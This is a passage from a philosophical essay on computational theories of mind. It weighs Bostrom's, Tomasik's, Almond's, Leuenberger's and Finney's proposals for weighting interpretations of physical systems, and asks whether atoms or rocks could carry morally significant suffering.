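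Bostrom imagines a series of computers made from such gates. At one end, the gates always follow their rule. They become less reliable along the series until, at the other end, their outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. For each computer, he considers only a run in which every gate happens to give the right output. Real hardware is never perfectly reliable, so computers near the reliable end must count as implementing the program. He finds it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. It also could not disappear piece by piece, with the sounds going before the colours, because the gates in each computer are all equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same, so one of these computers might produce 0.85 of a mind.

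To explain what 0.3 of a pain could be, Bostrom compares one person in pain with two people who have exactly the same pain. The second case contains more pain, though neither person feels it more strongly than the person in the first case, and he thinks the amount can also fall below one. The explanation relies on his view that an exact copy of a mind adds experience. It also implies that people could not tell by introspection how much of their experience there is.

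Someone could say instead that there is no fact about whether an unreliable computer runs the program. Bostrom replies that we could then adopt fractions of a mind as a more precise concept than our current one. But he gives no formula for the fraction, so gates that are right 99% of the time might produce 0.99 of a mind, or half of one.

Bostrom says there is no mind at all at the unreliable end of the series, even if every random output happens to be right, so going through the right states is not enough. The hot iron bar whose atoms happen to match a program belongs at this end, because the atoms that stand for a gate's output do not respond to the ones that stand for its inputs. On his argument alone, a rock would have no mind for the same reason.

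Under some labelling, a rock's atoms might follow a logic gate's rule slightly more often than chance, since they do affect one another. But Bostrom's argument rules out only a sudden jump in the amount of experience as gates become less reliable. The amount could fall smoothly, reach zero when the gates are right 60% of the time, and stay there. Finding welfare in rocks this way therefore requires the further claim that every departure from pure chance produces some experience.

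### Tomasik's weighted sum

Bostrom takes for granted which voltages in his computer stand for 0 and 1. Tomasik's proposal is for cases where the interpretation is itself in question. He would use every possible interpretation at once and give each a weight:

value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c).

Here p is a physical system, i is an interpretation of it, and c(p,i), or c for short, is the computation that p performs under i. V is the moral value of that computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The system's value is the sum of w × V over all interpretations, and the weights for any one system add up to 1. Suppose a chip has only three interpretations. The first has a weight of 0.7, and under it the chip runs a painful program with a value of −100. The second has a weight of 0.29, and under it the chip runs a weather forecast with a value of 0. The third is contrived and has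 a weight of 0.01, and under it the chip runs an ecstatic program with a value of 1,000. The chip's value is then −70 + 0 + 10 = −60.

Because the weights add up to 1, having infinitely many interpretations can't give a system infinite value unless the values of the computations are themselves unlimited. But the rule also gives a stone a full unit of weight to divide among its interpretations, even if none of them is any good. The total also depends on what counts as one system, which the formula doesn't specify. A stone has one unit of weight if we treat it as a whole, and perhaps 10²⁵ units if we treat each atom separately.

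Tomasik suggests several things that should raise or lower a weight, including the simplicity of the interpretation. If an interpretation separately assigns which voltage means 1 at every point on a chip, those assignments can contain the program the chip is supposed to be running.

Another way to weight implementations is by reliability. If we interpret a dog's brain as being in a state of thirst, we can predict that the dog will look for its water bowl. The molecules of a wall are in the same state under some mapping, but knowing this doesn't help us predict where they will go next.

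Tomasik also gives an interpretation less weight if it lacks counterfactual robustness. His example is a rule with two branches: if it is windy in London, Santa Claus travels to New York, and if it is calm, the Earth goes round the sun. On a calm day, events match the rule. But Santa would not have travelled if it had been windy, so the interpretation gets less weight than it would in a world where he would have. Tomasik doesn't reduce the weight to zero, because he shares Bishop's doubt that unused possibilities can matter that much to experience.

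Tomasik's last criterion is naturalness. Putting one atom next to another is a fairly direct way to represent 1 + 1 = 2. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 might be doing the same sum, but if we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4. He thinks the simplicity criterion may already account for this difference, since the binary reading needs more explanation.

A system's later behaviour can also narrow the choice of interpretation, including whether a state counts as pleasure or pain. Tomasik imagines a learning program that takes an action and receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111. It keeps taking the action, receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and then stops. Stopping is odd if the later rewards are read as ordinary binary numbers (15, 11 and 8), but it makes sense if they are read in a common code for negative numbers (−1, −5 and −8).

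### Measuring simplicity in bits

Tomasik suggests measuring an interpretation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which also appears in Müller's theory. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes a full description of the physical system and turns it into a description of the computation at each step. He then makes w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

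A toy case is a device with 1,000 wires, each at a high or low voltage, that runs for 100 steps. Under the plain interpretation, a high voltage means 1 on every wire.

| Interpretation | Extra bits needed | Weight compared with the plain one |
|---|---|---|
| High means 1 on every wire | 0 | 1 |
| The reading is reversed on every second wire | about 10 | about 1/1,000 |
| A separate choice for each wire | about 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
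| A new choice for each wire at every step | about 100,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³ |

Reversing every second wire is unusual but adds little to the description of an interpretation, because a short rule covers it. Most lists of 1,000 separate choices follow no rule, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. An interpreter who makes a new choice for each wire at every step can match any series of voltages to any program that fits on the wires, much as Putnam did with the rock.

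The last row can overstate the number of bits needed. Suppose 20,000 bits are enough to write down a painful program together with its input. An interpretation could then ignore the voltages and run the program itself, which would take 80,000 fewer bits. The same 20,000 bits would find the program in a stone. Requiring the interpretation to use the physical states hardly helps, because it could use them only to count the steps, like the reader who turned pages to the ticking of Moravec's clock. So the weight of a contrived interpretation need not keep shrinking as the run gets longer.

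Tomasik points out that weights based on K strongly favour short and simple computations. For example, we can interpret any physical process as a machine that passes from one state to another by calling everything before noon the first state and everything after it the second. This interpretation is brief and perfectly reliable. Whether such computations dominate total welfare depends on how little each is worth.

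He also tried treating the weights as probabilities. We would suppose that some computation, seen through some interpretation, generated the system's behaviour, and ask which computation was most likely, much as scientists choose between theories. Simpler computations start out more probable, but those that predict the behaviour in detail gain as evidence accumulates. With enough evidence, the most likely computation would be the laws of physics, and we would learn only that a brain's particles obey them.

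### Almond's hidden mind

Tomasik drew on the writer Paul Almond, who explained his own measure in 2009 in the discussion of steven0461's *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009). Almond imagines a mind in a virtual world that encrypts itself in small steps, each making it slightly harder to detect, and asks when it would cease to exist. He questions a natural answer, which is that the mind ceases to exist when the program needed to find it is as long as the mind's own program. If both programs are 10²¹ bits long, he sees no reason why adding one bit to the finding program should end the mind's existence.

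A commenter, SilasBarta, replied that anyone who needs such a long program to find a mind has just written the mind, and that nobody would buy a computer if they had to work out every answer separately to check it. Almond agreed that he would want a refund for such a computer, but said he would also want one if the finding program were one bit shorter than the program it found. SilasBarta's better objection was that the interpretation of random matter has to keep growing over time, while the interpretation of a PC stays the same. Almond answered that we might care about only ten seconds of computation, for which a fixed interpretation is enough. But even over ten seconds, the two interpretations would usually differ enormously in length.

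Almond's solution is that the hidden mind never ceases to exist but has less and less "measure". A mind's measure is the share of all possible finding programs that would find it. This measure is close to Tomasik's 2⁻ᴷ, because short programs make up most of that share, as they do in Müller's algorithmic probability.

The two differ over what the number means. Almond thinks a mind with low measure feels just as it would with high measure, and that the difference is only statistical. He imagines two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one, then makes the second slightly harder to find. You don't know which you are. If minds stopped being real once they were hard enough to find, your expectation of seeing blue would suddenly drop to zero at that point, and Almond thinks it should fall gradually instead. But someone who believes that both minds exist could still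 expect each colour equally, however well hidden one of them was.

### Brains, emulations and short descriptions

*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021) applies the same mathematics to a choice between a brain and a digital copy. A scientist scans a philosopher's brain and runs a detailed simulation of them in a simulated room. Each believes that the other is the copy. Both rooms have a red door and a blue door. If the original leaves by the red door, they will receive a large sum of money, but if the copy does, it will be tortured to death. If they leave by the blue door, nothing happens to the original, and the copy ends painlessly. The philosopher has to choose a door without knowing whether they are the original or the copy.

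Leuenberger answers by comparing the shortest programs that would produce the philosopher's experience in each case. Such a program would work out the history of the universe, find the mind within it, translate the physical events there into a description of what the neurons are doing, and derive the structure of the experience from that description. The two programs differ most in the translation. In a brain, the movement of electric charge is already close to the activity of the neurons. In the computer, it stands for binary numbers that represent, through several layers of software, the shapes and voltages of virtual neurons. If this makes the program for the computer case δ bits longer, the odds of being the original are 2^δ to 1. Twenty bits give odds of about a million to one, and Leuenberger expects the real difference to be much greater, so the philosopher takes the red door and collects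 the money.

Leuenberger prefers to read the result as the quantity of an emulation's consciousness, though he also considers reading it as the probability that the emulation is conscious at all. He concludes that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies, though one running on specialised hardware that worked more like neurons might be more conscious. In the story, the copy presumably reasons exactly as the original does and also takes the red door, but on Leuenberger's view its torture matters very little.

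He moves from probability to quantity mainly by analogy. If there are a thousand people in one place and ten in another, you are a hundred times more likely to be in the first, and it contains a hundred times more consciousness. But both ratios there come from the number of people. In the experiment there is one original and one copy, and the odds come from a rule about short programs. Someone could use the rule to guess which door to take and still deny that it measures how much the copy feels.

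Tomasik requires the weights for each system to add up to 1, so an interpretation is weighed only against other interpretations of the same object. A long interpretation on which a chip has a mind could still have most of the chip's weight if the alternatives were worse. Leuenberger compares different objects directly, so the same length would count heavily against the chip.

UDASSA extends this approach to every experience. The name combines "universal distribution", which is essentially the algorithmic probability that Müller uses, with "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on an online mailing list. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, presented it there as his best model of reality. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides each life into moments too short for any noticeable change and gives each moment a measure of roughly 2⁻ᴷ.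 It treats your present moment as a random draw in which moments with more measure are more likely.

Finney suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer in it. Picking one person from a list of ten billion takes about 33 bits. People who are easier to locate have more measure, so living beside an easily described landmark could make a person count for more. Physical size also affects measure. A computer two atoms thick would have about twice the measure of a computer one atom thick, because there are two equally short sets of directions to it.

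Finney's principle is that "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admits this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, so he considers only objects whose nature and complexity are similar to ours. This excludes most of what interests Tomasik, since the simplest things in physics may have some of the shortest descriptions.

In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) called the idea flawed but useful as a stepping stone. He worried that people would build it into an AI, which could then never accept that anything non-computable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory, a way of choosing actions without having to work out which observer one is.

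### What a key costs

Encryption is a good test of these weights because it makes a mind harder to find without changing the program it runs. Some supporters of weights based on description length accept that an encrypted mind's weight halves with each bit of the key. A 256-bit key would then multiply the weight by about 10⁻⁷⁷. A mind that had counted as much as one person would now count less than an atom does at Tomasik's break-even point of 10⁻⁷⁰.

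Strictly, Kolmogorov complexity does not give this result for ordinary encryption, because it measures only a program's length, not its running time. A short program could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and keep the one that turned the computer's states into an orderly computation, so the interpretation would not have to contain the key. The halving returns if the measure also counts running time. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys adds about 256 bits.

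The weight may also depend on where the key is. If the key is on a piece of paper beside the computer and we count the paper as part of the system, the interpretation can contain a short instruction to read the paper instead of the key itself. If someone takes the paper away, the interpretation gets longer. jessicata argues that this can't affect consciousness. Moving the key one centimetre farther away should make no difference, so neither should repeating the move until it is a light year away. Destroying it there should make no difference either, because the computer doesn't depend on such a distant event. If consciousness did need the key, it would stop when the key was destroyed and start again if someone later guessed it.

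A defender of the weights could lower the weight for every bit of the key, wherever the key is. But jessicata also imagines a company that encrypts the brain emulations it uses as workers, so that they will work without experiencing it, and decrypts the results with a key it has kept. If each bit of key halves the weight, the company has removed nearly all of the workers' suffering by changing the format of their data. Anyone who thinks the unencrypted workers suffer will find this hard to believe.

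### Whose measure of simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. We can switch languages by adding a translator, so the values of K in two languages never differ by more than the length of the translators between them. This difference is small compared with a very long description, but it may have a large effect on weights, because a translator of 300 bits can change the ratio of two weights by a factor of up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. We could even design a language in which one particular mapping from a rock to an experience of agony takes a single bit.

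Leuenberger proposes using the simplest possible universal computer. But identifying the simplest one requires a measure of simplicity, which the computer was supposed to provide. Müller accepts only the predictions on which all universal computers agree, but adding up welfare requires actual totals.

This arbitrariness is less of a problem for Tomasik than for most, because he doesn't think the weights describe a hidden fact. In his view, calling a physical system conscious is a way of classifying it, and the weights express how much we care about it under each interpretation. Choosing a language is then also a choice about what to care about, and people who choose differently have no obligation to accept the resulting numbers.

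Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience, objected to this view in 2017. He says that when you shake a bag of popcorn, you are torturing someone under some interpretation of its movements but not under others. On Tomasik's view, no fact determines which interpretation is right, and Johnson thinks this leaves people with no way to settle even ordinary disagreements. For example, Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also takes a computational view of the mind, is confident that they don't. Johnson instead proposes that exactly one mathematical object corresponds to each experience, and that the object's symmetry determines how pleasant the experience is.

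One reply is that "table" is vague too, yet we talk about tables without difficulty. Johnson answers that we also use "suffering" in unfamiliar cases, such as simulated brains and video-game characters, where shared usage no longer guides us. He is right that such weights could not resolve a dispute about popcorn, but this shows only that a fact would be useful, not that one exists. A realist who accepts weights also has to explain why one programming language is objectively the right one for measuring simplicity.

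Even with an agreed language, it isn't clear why a mind that is hard to find should matter less. Another commenter, loqi, pointed out in the discussion with Almond that "existing less" seems to make no difference to the encrypted mind itself, and Almond agreed. Almond's statistical reason for the weights concerns which mind you should expect to be, but a mind in agony still suffers even if you were unlikely to be it. A sum over infinitely many interpretations may also have no finite value unless the weights shrink. This is a practical reason to want some set of shrinking weights, but it doesn't show that the contrived interpretations should get less weight.

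A better reason to give a rock's mind less weight is that the mapping supplies structure that the rock lacks. This reason doesn't apply to an encrypted mind, because the key contains nothing about the mind's thoughts. Encryption makes the mind harder to find, but doesn't make it suffer less. Weighting by Kolmogorov complexity discounts both minds at the same rate, because it doesn't distinguish a mapping that contains a mind from a key that only reveals one.

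## How fast the weights must fall

A contrived interpretation may deserve only a tiny weight, but there is so much ordinary matter that tiny weights could still add up to a large total. Suppose that N systems carry out some computation, each with weight w, and that the computation has value V at full weight. Matter fails to dominate only if

N₁w₁V₁ + N₂w₂V₂ + … is much smaller than B,

where each term covers one kind of computation and B is the total for all brains and computers. V is the size of the value, whether the experience is pleasant or painful. Tomasik's comparison of hydrogen atoms with people has a single term. With 10⁸⁰ atoms and 10¹⁰ people, wV has to stay below 10⁻⁷⁰. Nobody has measured w or V, so any figures for them can only illustrate how the condition works.

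### Contrived minds in single particles

Tomasik's weights of 2⁻ᴷ halve with every extra bit in the interpretation. How many bits are enough depends on the number of places where a contrived mind could be. Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* suggests that atomic processes run so much faster than brains that they may matter more per second, which is a reason to count moments as well as particles. The shortest interval that physicists usually consider meaningful is the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. About 10⁶¹ Planck times have passed since the Big Bang, so 10⁸⁰ particles give about 10¹⁴¹ particle-moments, or 2⁴⁶⁸.

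| Bits needed to find the computation in a particle | Sum of the weights over all particle-moments |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹³⁸ |
| 470 | about 1/3 |
| 500 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁸⁸⁹ |

If a mapping takes more than roughly 470 bits to specify, all the particles in the observable universe together amount to less than one full implementation. A mapping from a particle to a particular person's mind has to include that person's memories, which presumably take many millions of bits. More matter would hardly help, since squaring the number of particle-moments would raise the threshold only to about 940 bits.

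The table also assumes that one particle can implement a whole computation. Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, quotes Almond's suggestion that a complex enough interpretation could find any algorithm in a single electron. Tomasik isn't sure, because an implementation usually needs a separate physical state for every computational state. If his doubt is justified, the sums for complex computations are even lower.

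The figure of many millions of bits is misleading because it is for one particular person, while a sum of the world's suffering includes every mind that can suffer. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill a million bits of memory, and if each has a weight of 2^−1,000,000, their weights add up to 1. The bits needed to specify the memories therefore cancel out in the total, leaving only the bits needed to specify the general design, meaning a program for some mind or other that can suffer. This design has to take more than 470 bits, which is about 59 characters of ordinary computer text. Hardly anyone would expect to write a mind in 59 characters, but the margin is much smaller than the bottom row of the table suggests.

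The design might also be shorter than it seems. Leuenberger assumes that rules much simpler than a mind can generate the whole history of the universe. If that is true, an interpretation could run those rules, without using the particle, and search the result for creatures in pain. It would still have to include the rules, a way to recognise such creatures and a way to read their experiences from the physics, so its length is probably thousands of bits rather than hundreds.

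The line at 470 bits also depends on the programming language we use to measure K. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that this choice matters little for prediction, because it adds only a limited number of wrong guesses before the evidence outweighs it. A sum of welfare has no later evidence to correct it, so a 300-bit translator between languages could permanently move the line to 170 or 770 bits. This makes no difference to a million-bit design, but it could change which side of the line a 600-bit design falls on.

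Tomasik suggests another way to estimate the weight of a contrived mind. He pictures the links between physical states and their meanings as arrows that move at random until they all happen to point the right way and pick out a brain in a wall. This should be about as rare as a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed when particles randomly come together in the right arrangement. He says he hasn't thought about this rigorously. If he is right, anyone who ignores the chance of Boltzmann brains forming nearby can also ignore contrived minds in walls, though either could become important if the universe lasts forever.

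### Simple computations

The top row of the table is a much harder problem because the two-state reading, which divides any process into before and after noon, takes very few bits to specify, so its weight hardly shrinks. Tomasik says its value may be small enough to stop it from dominating, but he also thinks we could accept the conclusion that "simple computations do dominate in ethical importance".

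Whether V is small enough depends on how it changes with the size of a computation. Suppose a human mind contains a billion bits, while the simplest computation contains one and has a weight close to 1 in every atom. If value is proportional to size, each atom counts for a billionth of a person, and the atoms outweigh humanity by a factor of 10⁶¹. If value rises with the square of size, they still outweigh it by a factor of 10⁵². For an atom to count for only 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person, value has to rise with nearly the eighth power of size.

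Under a rule that steep, a mind half the size of a human one would count about 1/220 as much. An insect with a mind a millionth of the size would count about 10⁻⁴⁷ as much, so all 10¹⁹ insects on Earth would matter far less than one person. Tomasik, who wants to give a quarter of his resources to insects and similar creatures, could hardly accept this. An even steeper rule, on which each extra bit doubles a mind's value, would make the atoms completely negligible, but adding 100 bits to a billion-bit mind would then multiply its value by 10³⁰.

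These figures give a brain full weight, which is generous. An interpretation that extracts a person's thoughts from a description of the particles in their head must include rules for identifying neurons and decoding their activity. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits, while a two-state reading of an atom takes ten. If the weights depend only on the length of the interpretation, the reading of an atom, even one in the person's own head, gets about 10³⁰⁰⁷ times as much weight as the person's thoughts. The atoms then dominate unless the simple computation is worth less than 10⁻³⁰⁷⁷ of a human experience.

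The threshold for contrived minds moves for the same reason. If reading a mind from a brain takes 10,000 bits, then writing one from scratch must take at least 10,470 bits to keep the total weight of all contrived minds below that of a single person. Writing a mind should take more bits than reading one, since a brain supplies most of the structure, but nobody knows how many more.

A supporter of weights could count only the bits an interpretation needs beyond the most natural reading of the same object. Brains would recover their full weight, but so would two-state readings of atoms, and the required value would return to 10⁻⁷⁰. Tomasik's other criteria don't help much, because a two-state reading can be perfectly reliable. The remaining option is to set V to exactly zero below some level of complexity. This would follow from Bostrom's view that a logic gate is far too simple for experience,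 but Tomasik rejects such sharp lines.

### How to cut up matter

All these sums depend on N, the number of systems, and physics doesn't determine what counts as one system. Counting a stone's atoms separately raises its total weight, but the problem also arises for minds that nobody would call contrived. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, imagines a China brain, in which the people of China telephone one another to carry out the processes of a single mind. If the collective is conscious, the same population without one unimportant member presumably is too, and we have to decide whether to count that group separately.

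The most inclusive view counts every group of atoms as a system. A set of N parts has 2^N subsets, so 10⁸⁰ atoms form 2^(10⁸⁰) systems, including one made of half your brain and half a stranger's. Each additional atom doubles the number. No weight that depends only on how we interpret a system, once we have picked it out, could fall fast enough to offset this growth.

Tomasik considers several narrower rules:

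- **Only the smallest or largest minds count.** The citizens stay conscious while they make up the China brain, and its consciousness differs from theirs, so either choice leaves someone out.
- **Only connected regions count.** This excludes the half-brains, but your body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead is still a separate system.
- **Only the smallest region that fits a template counts.** A template describes the processing behind one kind of experience, such as a certain fear. The extra air drops out, but there may be almost as many templates as there are subsets.

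In practice he uses what he calls a "hacky" method. He chooses the levels of organisation that stand out, such as citizens and the nation, picks out the individuals at each level, and adds them up. He accepts that the answer depends on the choice of levels, since one could count each chamber of a heart as well as the whole heart.

Another solution uses description length, reducing a system's weight for every bit needed to pick it out as well as every bit needed to interpret it. It takes about 30 bits to say which of 1.4 billion people to leave out of the China brain. Each version with one person missing therefore gets about one 1.4-billionth of the weight of the whole, and all these versions together add only about as much weight as one more China brain. Most of the 2^N subsets of N atoms have no description much shorter than N bits, so their weights shrink as fast as their number grows.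 With a suitable code, the weights of all subsets add up to no more than 1, however many atoms there are. Compact objects such as bodies and stones have short descriptions and keep most of the weight.

### The price of an address

The same penalty seems to remove the advantage that matter gets from having so many atoms. Picking out one of N equal things takes log₂ N bits, or about 266 bits for one of 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we add those bits to every interpretation, each atom's weight falls by a factor of 10⁸⁰, and all the atoms together count as much as one atom did before.

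But people have addresses too, of about 33 bits each in a population of ten billion. If we reduce the weight of each life for the length of its address in the same way, all ten billion people together count as much as one. If the population doubles, each address becomes one bit longer, each life counts half as much, and the total stays the same. More people at the same level of happiness would add no value, and nothing would be lost if half of humanity died painlessly and the survivors were as happy as before. The importance of your headache would even depend on how many people live in distant galaxies, because a larger population needs longer addresses.

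One could avoid this by using the same list of addresses for everything in the universe. Every location would then take 266 bits to specify, whether it held an atom or a person. In Leuenberger's example of a thousand people in one place and ten in another, the larger group would still contain a hundred times as much consciousness, because each person's weight would fall by the same factor. But the atoms would also still outweigh people by as much as before, since both totals would be divided by 10⁸⁰.

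A penalty for location stops large numbers of atoms from mattering only if it also stops large numbers of people from mattering. We could apply the penalty only to atoms, but we would need a reason to treat people differently. The most obvious reason is that people have minds and atoms don't, and anyone who already believes that doesn't need the penalty.

### Sums without an answer

If V has no upper limit, even a single stone could have an infinite or undefined value. Suppose that for every length K, the stone carries out a computation worth 2ᴷ under some interpretation. Weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, each of these computations contributes 1, so the sum is infinite. Much slower growth is enough if the value rises with K for every interpretation, because the number of interpretations nearly doubles with each added bit, which almost offsets the halving of the weight. Even a value equal to K would then give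 an infinite sum.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed this possibility under the post *What value extra copies?* One imagined deciding whether to run a simulation whose ordinary interpretation is pleasant but which also has countless longer interpretations, some of which might be horrible. Another replied that the weights fall exponentially, so the strange interpretations are negligible. The first then asked what would happen if the badness of the interpretations rose exponentially with their length. The second conceded that this was consistent, since weights measure how real something is and not how much to care about it. Someone could likewise assign an absurdly large disvalue to every penguin, which would be unreasonable but not contradictory.

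The second commenter conceded too little, because strange interpretations that are each negligible may not be negligible together. If the ordinary interpretation is 1,000 bits long, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. There can be more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ interpretations about 1,100 bits long, each with a weight of about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, and together they have more than 2⁸⁹⁹ times the weight of the ordinary one. They could matter a great deal even if none of them had an unusually large value, unless nearly all of them yielded only meaningless noise or their pleasures and pains cancelled out.

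Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a general result about such sums in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. The probabilities may be small, but they cannot all shrink faster than every computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untested action is undefined.

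The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function grows as fast as B(n), because a program could use such a function to calculate a number larger than the supposed maximum. De Blanc constructs hypotheses whose utility grows as fast as B(n), while their probabilities shrink only at a computable rate. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

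De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and values its whole sequence of perceptions. He suggests several ways out:

- The simplest is to put a limit on utility.
- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses.
- Its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem would not apply.
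- Its utility function could be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, which has no limit but still has a finite expected value. This works if probabilities halve with each successive program in a list, as in an example in his paper. It fails if they halve only with each extra bit of length.

De Blanc's theorem is about probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to weights on interpretations if any computation can be read into a stone. Even the ordinary view that a pain lasting twice as long is twice as bad gives a V without a limit, and a short program can specify a pain that lasts for more steps than anyone could write down. Tomasik's requirement that each computational state have its own physical state would limit V and exclude most of the troublesome interpretations, because a particle that has existed for 10⁶¹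 moments could then host a computation of at most 10⁶¹ steps.

One could also try to make sense of infinite sums. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes theories that rank gambles without giving them numerical values, and develops a method that uses hyperreal numbers, a system that includes infinite quantities of different sizes. The standard test case is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, and on the usual view a one in two chance of playing it is also worth an infinite amount. With hyperreal numbers, the chance is worth exactly half as much as the gamble. This method could be used to compare the infinite suffering in two stones, but any positive infinite quantity would still exceed the finite total for brains and computers. Even a finite sum for ordinary matter could exceed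 that total, since limiting V to the value of one human experience still allows 10⁸⁰ atoms to be worth up to 10⁸⁰ human experiences.

### Choosing a weight for its results

There are up to about 2ᴷ interpretations of length K, so a weight that depends only on length must fall at least about as fast as 2⁻ᴷ, or the weights will add up to infinity. This gives the halving in 2⁻ᴷ some independent support, which helps because a critic may call a rule ad hoc if it was adopted to keep stones from dominating.

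The online post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* suggests another reason. If one program is a thousand bits shorter than another, it leaves room for a thousand more bits that don't affect the output, so it has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many equivalent versions. Simple results would therefore get exponentially more weight even if we weighted all programs equally up to some enormous length, such as 10⁹⁰ bytes. This supports Almond's idea of measuring a mind by the share of programs that find it, but it doesn't show that a pain is worse when more programs find it.

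Neither argument is about stones, so someone could accept 2⁻ᴷ before discovering that it makes rich contrived minds negligible. A steeper rule such as 4⁻ᴷ would make them even more negligible, but without an independent argument for it, the only reason to prefer it would be that result.

Choosing a rule partly for its results can be reasonable. Many moral philosophers use reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Tomasik proposes something similar for judging how bad an experience is. In his example, he rates a minute of drowning at −50 and a minute of burning alive at −400, but a general theory based on such ratings implies that drowning is much worse than −50. He might then revise his rating instead of the theory. He thinks the weights express how much we care, so he can also revise them when they conflict with something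 he cares about more.

People who believe there is a hidden fact about whether stones suffer have less freedom to choose a rule, because a rule's convenience is no evidence that it is true. They can still treat their conviction that stones don't matter as evidence. But most people form that conviction by thinking about one stone, or a few, and they would be just as convinced if each atom had 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person's sentience. Ordinary moral judgement is much better evidence about whether the deaths of five billion people would be a loss, so the penalty for location is hard to accept even though it comes from the same mathematics as 2⁻ᴷ.

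Rules based on the length of an interpretation do little to reduce the weight of the simplest computations, because their interpretations are already about as short as they can be. Someone who wants to keep these computations from dominating the total has to show that V is zero, or less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's welfare, for a system that only passes from one state to another.

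## Whether fundamental physics could contain suffering

Weighting interpretations cannot settle whether the simplest physical processes have any value. Tomasik thinks they do. He argues that particles, under an ordinary description, behave in ways that faintly resemble how suffering animals behave, so his case doesn't depend on contrived mappings.

### From reflexes to repulsion

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares a hand that touches a hot stove with two protons placed close together. The hand pulls back and the protons fly apart, so both follow the rule "if a certain condition holds, withdraw", although the reflex involves vastly more machinery. One could object that a reflex isn't conscious either. Tomasik replies that a burn becomes "neurally famous", and so more conscious, when it has many effects in the brain beyond the reflex. The repulsion of two protons could likewise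 affect many neighbouring systems and leave traces from which a physicist could later infer that it had happened.

He draws similar parallels with other physical systems. A metal ball takes in several forces, combines them into a net force and moves accordingly. A magnetically levitated train sinks under gravity until the magnets push it back up, then settles at a steady height, somewhat like a body keeping a steady temperature. Because of such parallels, he denies that there is a sharp line between simple matter and animals that can suffer.

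Tomasik also suspects that we ignore small things out of bias, since people often say they care little about insects because insects are tiny. But a ribbon tied round an oak tree and the state of a microscopic transistor can carry the same yes-or-no message, and if insect-sized devices ran human minds, we would try not to step on them. This is a good reason not to dismiss electrons for being small, but it doesn't answer the objection that they are simple, and Tomasik agrees that complexity matters.

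The speed of atomic processes could also matter, but in modern quantum mechanics electrons have no orbits that could be counted as moments of experience. An undisturbed hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state is in a stationary state, in which nothing observable changes, so only its encounters with light and other particles could count as events. In the older picture of the atom, the electron circles the nucleus nearly 10¹⁶ times a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a thousand times. If each of those orbits counted as a moment of experience, the break-even sentience for an atom would fall by about thirteen more orders of magnitude.

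Tomasik's most abstract argument is that a graph of total suffering against the size of the things that suffer would probably peak at one end, because a peak in the middle requires a more complicated curve. A sceptic would expect a peak in the middle, because brains are complicated objects of medium size.

### Degrees of fit

In 2016 Tomasik discussed his view with Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*, they agreed that consciousness is physical, depends on how a system functions, and probably has no sharp boundary, but they disagreed about consciousness in electrons.

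Tomasik compares a concept to a cluster of typical examples, and the closer a thing is to the centre of the cluster, the better it fits the concept. For example, a human might fit "conscious" to a degree of 99% and an electron to 0.01%, while a turtle might fit "mammal" to 0.1%. On this view, everything fits every concept at least slightly, because nothing is infinitely far from the centre.

Muehlhauser replied that we don't use concepts this way. An electron isn't even slightly furniture, and someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel a little affection for sea slugs. He called Tomasik's panpsychism an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik answered that very low scores matter when someone is trying to maximise a total. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible might have to choose between one table and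 an unimaginably large number of electrons, and would then need to decide whether an electron counts as a table to any degree.

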